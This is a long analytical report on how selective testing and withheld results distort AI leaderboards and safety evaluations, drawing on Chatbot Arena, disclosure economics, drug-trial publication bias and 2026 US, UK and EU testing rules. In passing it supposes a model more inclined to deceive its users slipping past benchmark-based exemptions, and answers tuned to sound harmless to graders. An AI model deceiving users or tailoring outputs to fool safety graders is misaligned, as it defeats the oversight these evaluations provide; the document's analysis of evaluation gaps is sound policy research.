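Fresh votes remove only the luck shown in the last column. When versions differ a lot, the highest scorer is usually the best one, so private testing can raise a score by 39 points with luck accounting for less than 4 of them. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead a selection bias and stress that it never disappears, however many votes come in. LMArena's view is more convincing for someone who will use the chosen version, because that version is better by the leaderboard's standard. The critics have a stronger case about fairness, since a developer that submits only one version can't pick the best of several. Nobody has published how much Meta's 27 versions differed,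 so it is unclear which row is closest to Meta's case.

Even a real gain in Arena score means only that voters would prefer the model's answers more often. A version could win votes by sounding friendlier or more confident without being more accurate, and it would still lead after more votes from people with the same tastes.

Singh and colleagues tested whether developers can train models to suit Arena voters' tastes. They trained a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data and compared the results on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI judge. Arena data improved the model's win rate by up to 112% in relative terms. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, stayed about the same, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard involves no human voters and that the 112% doesn't measure gains on the real leaderboard. The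 two rank models in general very similarly, but a model trained specifically on Arena data might gain less with people than with the AI judge. The experiment is better evidence that training on Arena data can improve a score without improving general knowledge than of how many points a developer would gain.

Private testing also gives developers more of this data. When Cohere's team ran three private versions instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The operators do not object to developers using such data, and said in a statement reported by The Decoder that helping models suit the preferences of millions of people was a good thing. That position is reasonable for a leaderboard meant to measure preferences, but it would not be reasonable for a safety evaluator if developers learned to produce answers that merely sounded harmless to its graders.

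### The Llama 4 model that voters ranked

In April 2025, Chatbot Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released for download. According to LMArena's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the policy as LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and update its rules.

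The only remedy for this problem is to collect votes on the released model. The problem is not due to luck, so a million more votes on the customised version would only give a more precise score for a model that people could not download.

### How often the top model is really the best

A ranking can put the wrong model first even if every developer submits one model and publishes the result. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which scores models on benchmark questions instead of votes. When the researchers redrew the sample of questions, the top-ranked model was the true best only 0–58% of the time. They propose publishing a list of every model that could plausibly be best, designed to include the true best at least 95% of the time. On the six tasks they studied, those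 lists contained 8 to 35 models. Their simulation of Chatbot Arena showed the same kind of instability.

A model wrongly ranked first may still be nearly as good as the best one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks and rank the models again to estimate how much top scores overstate performance. They measure how far each new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set, then scale the result down to allow for the smaller sample. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

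On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point adjustment. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 models. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

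The correction assumes that every model being compared is known. If a developer tests 27 versions and publishes one, the calculation omits the other 26, and the correction will probably be too small.

When the leading models' scores are close, a few votes can also change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes, chosen for their effect on the ranking, can change which model comes first. With scores that close, an 11-point advantage from private testing would often be enough to change the top model too.

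### What the operators have changed

In its reply, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model received another 2,000 votes. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September is broader but less precise, marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive. It also states that all developers may test several versions. LMArena had also begun publishing a list of retired models and promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it.

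Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) deals more directly with the Llama 4 problem. A developer can now have a model ranked shortly before its general release, but must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will get. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Arena also refuses to stop testing a public model once testing has begun, and publishes the score whatever it is.

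Arena can also discard old votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog doesn't include a reason. Scoring every model only on votes cast after its release would immediately remove the effect of luck in private testing from the scores, though they would be less precise at first.

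Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish the scores of all private versions permanently, limit how many each developer could test, and disclose the number. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes none of these measures. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is finished. Once a score loses its preliminary mark, luck from private testing should have little effect on it, but readers still can't tell how many versions the developer tested.

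## What can be inferred from the results a developer shows and those it withholds?

Readers who can't see how a developer's abandoned versions scored on Chatbot Arena could assume that the hidden scores were bad. If every reader does this, then in the simplest case economists have studied, developers gain nothing by hiding a result.

### Why developers might disclose everything

Suppose five developers' systems score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a safety test. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. Customers judge a silent developer by the average score of all the silent developers.

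Suppose five developers have scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and customers know these scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, customers expect 70 from each developer, so those with 80 and 90 do better by publishing. Customers then expect 60, the average of the remaining scores, from each silent developer. The developer with 70 now gains by publishing, which lowers the average for the remaining two to 55, so the developer with 60 publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the last developer has 50, whether or not it publishes.

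Economists call this process *unravelling*. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. If it worked for AI tests, nobody would need to force developers to disclose their results. But it works only if customers can check a published score, know that every silent developer has one, and treat silence as bad news. Publishing must also do the developer little harm. If it did as much harm as losing 6 points, for example because the details would help competitors or attackers, the developer with 60 would stay silent too.

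### When silence has an innocent explanation

Customers often don't know whether a silent developer has a result at all. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty can stop the unravelling, because a company withholding bad results looks the same as one that has no results.

Suppose there are five more developers whose systems are just as good on average, but who never ran the test. Customers can't tell them apart from developers who are hiding a score. The developers that scored 70, 80 and 90 still publish. The other seven stay silent, and customers expect about 66 from each of them, so the developers that scored 50 and 60 are better off saying nothing. If only one developer in ten had no score, customers would expect less of a silent developer, and only the developer that scored 50 would hide its result.

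The same thing happens with a test that systems pass or fail. In the example of 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, suppose developers test a random half and announce only the passes. Customers then can't tell the 90 systems that failed from the 500 that nobody tested. About 16% of these 590 systems are unsafe. A developer whose system has failed knows that it has a 50% chance of being unsafe, but its customers have no reason to put the chance above 16%.

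Unravelling can also stop because customers don't react to silence. Suppose all five original developers have scores and 60% of customers assume that a silent developer is average, while the other 40% reason correctly. The developers that scored 50 and 60 both stay silent, because customers on average expect 64 from them, which is higher than either score.

### Several good results out of an unknown number

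A developer that publishes results may have run many more tests than it reports. Suppose it announces that its system passed three tests, each of which fails 90% of unsafe systems and passes 90% of safe ones, with independent errors. If 10% of systems are unsafe and the developer ran only those three tests, the chance that its system is unsafe is about 1 in 6,600. If it would have run twenty tests regardless of the results and announced any three that the system passed, the chance is about 1 in 29.

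Mike Felgenhauer and Elisabeth Schulte (2014) modelled someone who can run tests unobserved and hide the unfavourable results. The favourable results can still be informative, because they are harder to produce for a bad product. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) applies this idea to a regulator that sees only the successful trials a company chooses to report. A company with a better product needs fewer trials to get each success, so it spends less on them.

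Suppose each AI test costs \$10 million and approval is worth \$1 billion. If a safe system passes nine times in ten and an unsafe one passes one time in ten, each pass costs about \$11 million on average for the safe system and \$100 million for the unsafe one. If an evaluator required eleven passes, approval would cost an average of about \$122 million for a safe system and \$1.1 billion for an unsafe one. Developers that knew their systems were unsafe would not seek approval, even though they could hide every failure. This is the deterrence condition again, and it fails when testing is cheap. At \$10,000 a test, the evaluator would have to require more than 10,000 passes to deter them.

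Another complication, according to Malladi, is that some companies have cheaper trials or better marketing. A company with a mediocre product and low costs may report as much favourable evidence as one with a good product and high costs.

### When the best result is more informative than a random one

Di Tillio and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows how a developer picks results is often wrong to prefer a randomly chosen result to one the developer picked because it looked good.

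In a simple example, a product is either good or bad, and its score is its true quality plus luck. An evaluator accepts the product if the score is above a cutoff. The example compares an evaluator that sees one random score with one that sees the highest of several scores for the same product and adjusts its cutoff to allow for this.

Suppose unsafe AI systems score 50 on average and safe ones 75.6, and scores vary by chance along a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the evaluator sees one random score per system and sets the cutoff at 62.8, 10% of unsafe systems pass and 10% of safe systems fail. If each developer runs the test twice and shows the higher score, the evaluator can keep false passes at 10% by raising the cutoff to 66.3, and only 3.1% of safe systems then fail. If developers show the highest of ten scores, keeping false passes at 10%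 requires a cutoff of 73.1, and only about one safe system in 10,000 fails.

The result depends on how luck is distributed. The table shows the share of safe systems that fail when the evaluator always sets the cutoff so that 10% of unsafe systems pass. In each row, the gap between safe and unsafe systems is large enough that, with a single random score, 10% of unsafe systems would pass and 10% of safe systems would fail.

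| Distribution of luck | One random score | Highest of two | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Gumbel | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Exponential | 10% | 29% | 37% |

If luck is normally distributed, very high scores are so rare that the highest of ten usually falls within a narrow range. The evaluator can subtract the amount luck is expected to have added and get a more precise estimate of the system's true level than one random score would give. If luck follows an exponential distribution, extreme luck is more common, and the highest of ten scores varies more than a single score does. The Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, lies between the two. With this distribution, choosing the highest score raises the result by a fixed amount without changing how much it varies, so subtracting that amount gives an estimate as precise as one random score.

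The general condition uses $F(\varepsilon)$, the probability that luck adds no more than $\varepsilon$ to a score. When the evaluator sees a single score, choosing it from a larger number always helps if

$$\log\left(-\log F(\varepsilon)\right)$$

is a concave function of $\varepsilon$, meaning that its graph bends downwards. It always hurts if the function is convex, and makes no difference if the graph is a straight line, as it is only for the Gumbel distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar result, under a stronger condition, for an evaluator that sees several of the highest scores.

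An evaluator that saw all ten scores would do at least as well as one that saw a single score, whether chosen or random, so this result doesn't mean that developers should hide scores. The result also applies only to a particular kind of selection. If a developer shows a random score from those above some threshold, the evaluator does worse than with a random score from all ten when luck is normally distributed.

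The evaluator must also see the actual score. If a developer retests a system until it passes and reports only the pass, the evaluator can't apply a higher cutoff. Repeated testing helps by averaging out luck, so it doesn't help with a hazard that the test misses every time.

Some examiners let candidates choose their subject. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on the one they prefer. The examiners know that there were two, so they can allow for the choice when marking.

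An evaluator with little time may even prefer to see only the best result. Di Tillio and colleagues consider an evaluator that pays for each result it examines and a developer that pays for the tests. If the evaluator commits to examining one result, the developer has a reason to run many tests and submit the best result, which can be very informative if luck is normally distributed. When testing is cheap enough for the developer, the evaluator does better this way than by letting unravelling occur and having to examine every result. But it must correctly anticipate how many tests the developer will run.

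### When nobody knows how many results there were

In an earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) also consider an evaluator that is unsure how many scores the developer chose from. Suppose half of all developers test once and half show the highest of ten scores, and the evaluator can't tell which is which. If luck is normally distributed, the evaluator needs a cutoff of 70.6 to keep the overall false-pass rate at 10%. About 15% of safe systems then fail, compared with 10% if everyone tested once and 5% if the evaluator knew how many times each developer had tested.

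Nearly all the safe systems that fail come from developers that test only once. About 31% of these developers' safe systems fail, compared with almost none of the other developers'. An honest developer therefore has a strong reason to start testing in private as well.

A little uncertainty does less harm. If developers could test either once or twice, about 8% of safe systems would fail, which is still better than if everyone tested once. Di Tillio and colleagues find the same pattern in their example, except when the evaluator is already strongly inclined to approve the product.

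An evaluator may also not know that developers selected which scores to show. If it keeps its cutoff at 62.8 while developers show the higher of two scores, false passes rise from 10% to 19% and false fails drop from 10% to 1%. The evaluator is no worse off than before if safe and unsafe systems are equally common and both errors are equally harmful. But if developers show the highest of ten scores, 65% of unsafe systems pass, and the small reduction in false fails doesn't offset this.

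An evaluator that is very worried about false passes can benefit from selection it doesn't know about. If it considers a false pass about 23 times as bad as a false fail and the two kinds of system are equally common, its best cutoff for a random score is 75. When the developer instead shows the higher of two scores, false passes rise from 0.6% to 1.2% but false fails fall from 47% to 23%, which leaves even this evaluator better off. When the developer shows the highest of ten, false passes rise to 6% and the evaluator is much worse off than with a random score. A strict cutoff therefore gives some protection against unnoticed selection, but only if the selection is limited.

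### What happened to the missing antidepressant trials

To measure how selection distorts published evidence, researchers need a list of all the tests, including unpublished ones. Turner, Matthews and colleagues got such a list from the FDA for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and report the results whatever they are. Turner and colleagues found 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article about each trial.

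| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also looked more effective in the published articles, with an average advantage over a placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, against 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published figure was higher for each of the 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

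A doctor who assumed that every missing trial was a failure would have been right about 22 of the 23, as the unravelling argument predicts. But doctors reading journals had no easy way of knowing which trials were missing, so the companies would have had little to lose by choosing not to publish them. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies and authors had failed to submit the articles or the journals had rejected them.

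Another 11 trials did appear in journals, so doctors had no missing article to make them suspect a bad result. Each trial had failed on the main outcome that the company had given the FDA in advance, but its article emphasized a different, positive result. Nine of the articles did not report the original main outcome.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the same title, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. Five negative trials of vilazodone remained unpublished. New rules on registering trials and reporting their results probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to ignore.

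The bias may be smaller for other drugs. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* also used FDA records and found that 4 of 24 trials were unpublished, and all 4 had unfavourable results. The association between a trial's outcome and its publication was not statistically significant, though 24 trials are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

### Positive results before and after registration

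Public registers of trials can prevent researchers from choosing the main outcome after they have seen the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were publicly registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before their results appeared.

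Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them get published, so missing trials can't explain much of the change. They also found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so it's unlikely that the new drugs did worse just because they were compared with better treatments. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which the researchers might have presented as the main result without registration.

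This compares only two periods, so other changes around 2000 could have contributed to the difference. Better routine care may have left less room for new treatments to help, and Kaplan and Irvin mention a decline in approvals of new heart drugs. The dates are also a problem, because 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000. Many researchers had therefore probably planned their trials, and perhaps chosen their main outcomes, before registering them.

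Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This 25-percentage-point gap is about half the drop that Kaplan and Irvin observed. Even this gap may overstate the effect of registration, since researchers who don't register their trials may be less careful in other ways.

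Registration also doesn't generally lower the success rate to 8%. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* found that, among large registered trials, 30 of 55 industry-funded trials and 7 of 28 others met their main objective. But only these 83 of the 344 trials in the sample had disclosed results, so selection may have affected these figures too.

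### Registering AI tests in advance

An AI developer could register a test before it knew the result by recording which version of the system it would test, which test it would use, under what conditions, and what would count as a pass. It would add the result later, and if it didn't, everyone could see that the result was missing.

A register of tests would restore the assumption that fails in Dye's argument, that customers know which systems have been tested. When developers tested half of the 1,000 systems and announced only the passes, the 90 failures were hidden among 500 untested systems. With a register, customers could see which 90 systems had been tested without an announced result, and would put their chance of being unsafe at 50% instead of 16%. Developers would then gain nothing by hiding a failure. The evaluator could also use the register to see how many attempts a developer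 had made and set the right cutoff for the highest score.

The main objection to registering every test is that AI developers test constantly. A drug company runs a few large trials over several years, but an AI developer may run automatic tests on every saved copy of a model during training. Registering all of them would produce thousands of entries about unfinished systems that nobody will use, and readers would struggle to find the missing results that matter. Developers might also test less if they had to publish every bad result, and so miss dangers they could have fixed early.

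Developers could be asked to register only the tests they plan to cite as evidence of safety, much as the FDA requires for trials that support an application. A developer could test as much as it liked in private, then choose a final version and register one test of it with new questions. Lucky scores in the private tests would not carry over to the new one, and the developer couldn't change what counted as a pass afterwards. But it could still rehearse by privately running a close copy of the registered test, which an AI developer can often do cheaply, while few drug companies could afford to run a full Phase III trial in secret before the official one. If the private and registered tests share the same errors, passing the registered one may add little evidence of safety.

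Developers could also register the number of private tests without the details, and a rough number may be enough. If luck is normally distributed and the versions are equally good, the evaluator needs a cutoff of 80.7 for the highest of 100 scores and 82.8 for the highest of 200, so a developer that ran 200 tests but reported 100 would gain only about two points. The difference between one test and ten matters much more, because it raises the cutoff by ten points. However, copies saved during training usually differ in quality, so the evaluator would also need to know roughly how much they varied.

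Outsiders would find it hard to check even a rough number of tests. A clinical trial involves patients, hospitals and suppliers who know it took place, but a private AI test may leave no record outside the developer's computers. A register of tests would be most reliable for those the evaluator runs itself.

Developers would also need a reason to fill in the results. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company doesn't report its trials, and medical journals can reject articles about unregistered ones. Without such pressure, many entries may stay empty. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that only 36% of completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov had posted results for 2007, the year the site's results database opened, and that the share for earlier years was between 8.7% and 24.5%.

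## What do AI developers choose under the testing arrangements of 2026?

Drug companies that seek FDA approval must report their trials whatever the results, but AI developers have far more control over what outsiders test. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they decide whether a government examines a model before its release. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to outside tests of their most advanced models, but they judge whether a model qualifies for an exemption. Public documents describe developers' options fairly clearly but contain much less information about which ones they choose.

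### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISSI (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, tests models under agreements with individual developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from NIST, the centre's parent agency. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

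The statement includes neither a count of the models that the same developers kept back nor any mention of a duty to submit every new one. Forty evaluations could cover nearly every important model, or only those that developers were happy to share. Without that count, nobody outside can estimate the ratio of submission rates, $s_u/s_s$, on which the meaning of a pass depends. Nothing in the statement suggests that a developer withheld a model because it expected a bad result, but the statement would look the same if one had.

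Test results are also harder for readers to see than before. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre has no permanent head, and two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer relationship could bring the centre more money and influence. Either way, a developer whose model did badly can now pass for one whose model was never tested, as in Dye's argument.

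A separate programme began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

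The developer therefore decides whether to ask, whether to grant access and, within the 30 days, how long access lasts. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release, so the developer could still change the model afterwards. Because the order concerns only cyber capabilities, a developer could take part fully without the government testing its model for chemical or biological hazards under this programme.

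Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. This protection is incomplete, because the order lets officials share assessments with developers where appropriate. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from working out which models should have been submitted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

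The developers that matter most, those that expect their models to qualify, have little incentive to ask. Asking could delay a release by a month, which would cost \$50 million in the earlier example of a system that earns \$1 billion over 20 months, and the order sets no penalty for not asking. These developers may still take part because they value good relations with the government or because the test can run while they prepare the release. This is only an inference from the rules, and there is no public record of which developers asked.

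The detailed rules are in a voluntary framework that the White House completed by its deadline of 1 August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework's tests assess what models could do in a cyberattack. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

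Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed its AI review framework with selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and more than 25 organisations have asked for its publication. A large developer that has read the rules can plan what to submit and when, while a small one may submit nothing because it doesn't know how the process works. A small developer's absence is therefore weak evidence that it has something to hide.

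Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies also promised audits and third-party evaluations in a one-page voluntary accord in September. By early December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent board committees conduct a first compliance review by 31 January 2027. These commitments may lead to more outside testing, but the developer still hires the auditor.

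State laws apply to models above a set size, whether or not the developer volunteers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, uses essentially the same thresholds. SB 53 doesn't require developers to submit models to outside evaluators. But when a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A large developer that avoids outside tests must therefore disclose this, so customers no longer have to guess whether a developer that reports no outside test had one.

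### The United Kingdom

UK AISI also relies on cooperation. Developers have given it early access to important models, including the Claude snapshots described earlier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised UK AISI for recruiting technical staff without having any regulation to enforce. According to Associated Press, its budget is about eight times the \$10 million a year that its US counterpart has, but the extra money doesn't help it test models that developers don't share.

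The US government reportedly asked in September 2026 to test new models before the UK did. The order could affect what a British pass means. If the release date is fixed, the British institute may have less time to test, and it may receive a model that the developer has already changed in response to the American findings. The change is an improvement if it removed a real fault, but if it removed only the signs that the American test detected, a similar British test would probably miss the fault too. There is no public evidence that any developer has used the order of testing in this way.

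### What the EU code leaves to the developer

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could spread widely. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Developers can comply by following the voluntary code of practice. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could qualify within a few years unless the EU updated the threshold.

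Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and any other systemic risks the developer identifies. One of two exemptions applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

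The other exemption applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The developer assesses this separately for each risk, so a model may need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and hazardous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
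- The developer knows of no difference in the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

An outside evaluator need not have tested the reference model either. Any model released before the EU published the chapter qualifies if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A newer reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, but that assessment can omit outside tests if the developer couldn't find an evaluator. The wording suggests that a model exempted as "similarly safe" can't become a reference for the next one, since it has skipped parts of the full assessment. If so, a developer can't move far from a tested model in a series of small steps.

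These conditions are demanding as written, and the code requires a wide safety margin to allow for measurement error. The exemption is also sensible, because evaluators are scarce and testing the most capable model in a family is probably a better use of their time than testing every model equally. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three Claude models of different sizes at once. If the developer can show that the largest, Opus, is safe, it may not need to repeat all the work for Sonnet, provided it applies similar safeguards.

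In effect, though, the exemption turns the developer's own benchmarks into a screening test that determines which models an outsider sees. For example, if 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and the benchmarks exempt 90% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones, the other 180 go to an evaluator. The evaluator's test is equally accurate, and its errors are independent of the benchmarks' errors. The developers release every system that is exempt or passes.

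| Route to release | Safe released | Unsafe released | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from outside testing | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Passed the outside test | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Both routes together | 891 | 19 | 2.1% |

The evaluator has less than a fifth of the work, but the number of unsafe systems released rises from 10 to 19. The result is the same as letting every system that fails take one independent retest, because a system needs to pass only one of the two tests. In the table, systems that passed an outside test are about eight times as likely to be unsafe as those that never took one, because the systems sent to the evaluator were those with worrying benchmark results. A customer who treated outside testing as a mark of quality would therefore choose the riskier group.

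Real benchmarks may be better or worse than this at identifying dangerous models. They are likely to do worst when a hazard doesn't depend much on capability. For example, a model that scores no higher than its predecessor could still be more inclined to deceive its users. The code requires the developer to consider any such difference it knows about, but outside tests are partly meant to find differences the developer has missed.

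If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. None of this shows that developers have misused the exemption, and a developer could apply it honestly and still miss a hazard.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these arrangements focus on release, so a model that a developer uses only internally can go without outside testing. The EU code requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. It also requires lighter tests during development, but these don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations, including the requirement for independent evaluators. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months without an outsider examining it.

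An internal model can still cause harm, so METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. It also points out that stopping use of an internal model doesn't remove all the risk, because someone can still steal the model while the company keeps a copy.

Internal models may also be less safe on average than released ones. In the example of 1,000 systems, half of the 180 that fail are unsafe, compared with 1.2% of those that pass. If developers used the rejected systems internally instead of deleting them, their employees would work with a more dangerous group of systems than the public would.

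Outsiders usually see only models that are about to be released, but there is at least one documented exception. NIST's statement confirms that CAISI tested state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May 2026, so early access is possible when a developer agrees to it. The statement doesn't show whether those models were in internal use, awaiting release or abandoned. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. These summaries give the state some information about internal models, but the developers make the assessments themselves.

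### When the tested version is not the released version

To finish before the release date, an evaluator usually has to start testing an unfinished model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, instead of the final model. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said it was bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released.

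The tested and released versions of a model can score very differently, as happened with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. The preview scored 76% with a limited amount of computing and 88% with much more. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again, and it scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that every released setting used less computing than the preview.

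This case doesn't show that OpenAI chose a flattering version for a safety test. The benchmark measures reasoning, where a high score is good publicity, and developers often keep working on a model after an early demonstration. If the puzzles had tested dangerous capabilities, the preview would have exaggerated the danger of the released model. It would be more worrying if a developer submitted an early checkpoint and later training made it more capable, because the test would then understate the danger. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena is closer to a deliberate choice, but Chatbot Arena measures voters' preferences rather than safety.

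Even a small chance of an important change can matter when most systems are safe. Suppose 10 unsafe systems and 810 safe ones pass, and further training then makes 2% of those safe systems unsafe. That adds about 16 unsafe systems and raises the unsafe share of those that passed from 1.2% to 3.2%. Even a perfect test of the checkpoints would pass all 900 safe systems, and later training would make 18 of them unsafe.

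The EU code has two provisions that could help outsiders find such differences. Before release, the developer must describe to the EU's AI Office the versions it plans to release and how their risks and safeguards differ. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market for each risk, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as "similarly safe" are exempt here too. Developers may not train on the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

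### Days instead of weeks

According to the same Financial Times report, OpenAI gave staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. The report linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. Such pressure would reduce testing time even if no developer wanted to hide a hazard.

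The EU code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. The 30-day maximum in the US order is only slightly longer. Neither figure guarantees how much time an evaluator will get, because the EU figure is an example and the US figure is an upper limit on voluntary access.

The accuracy lost by shortening a test depends on how quickly evaluators find problems. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of unsafe systems in 20 working days and has the same chance each day of finding a remaining hazard. Specificity stays at 90%, and the developers submit all 1,000 systems.

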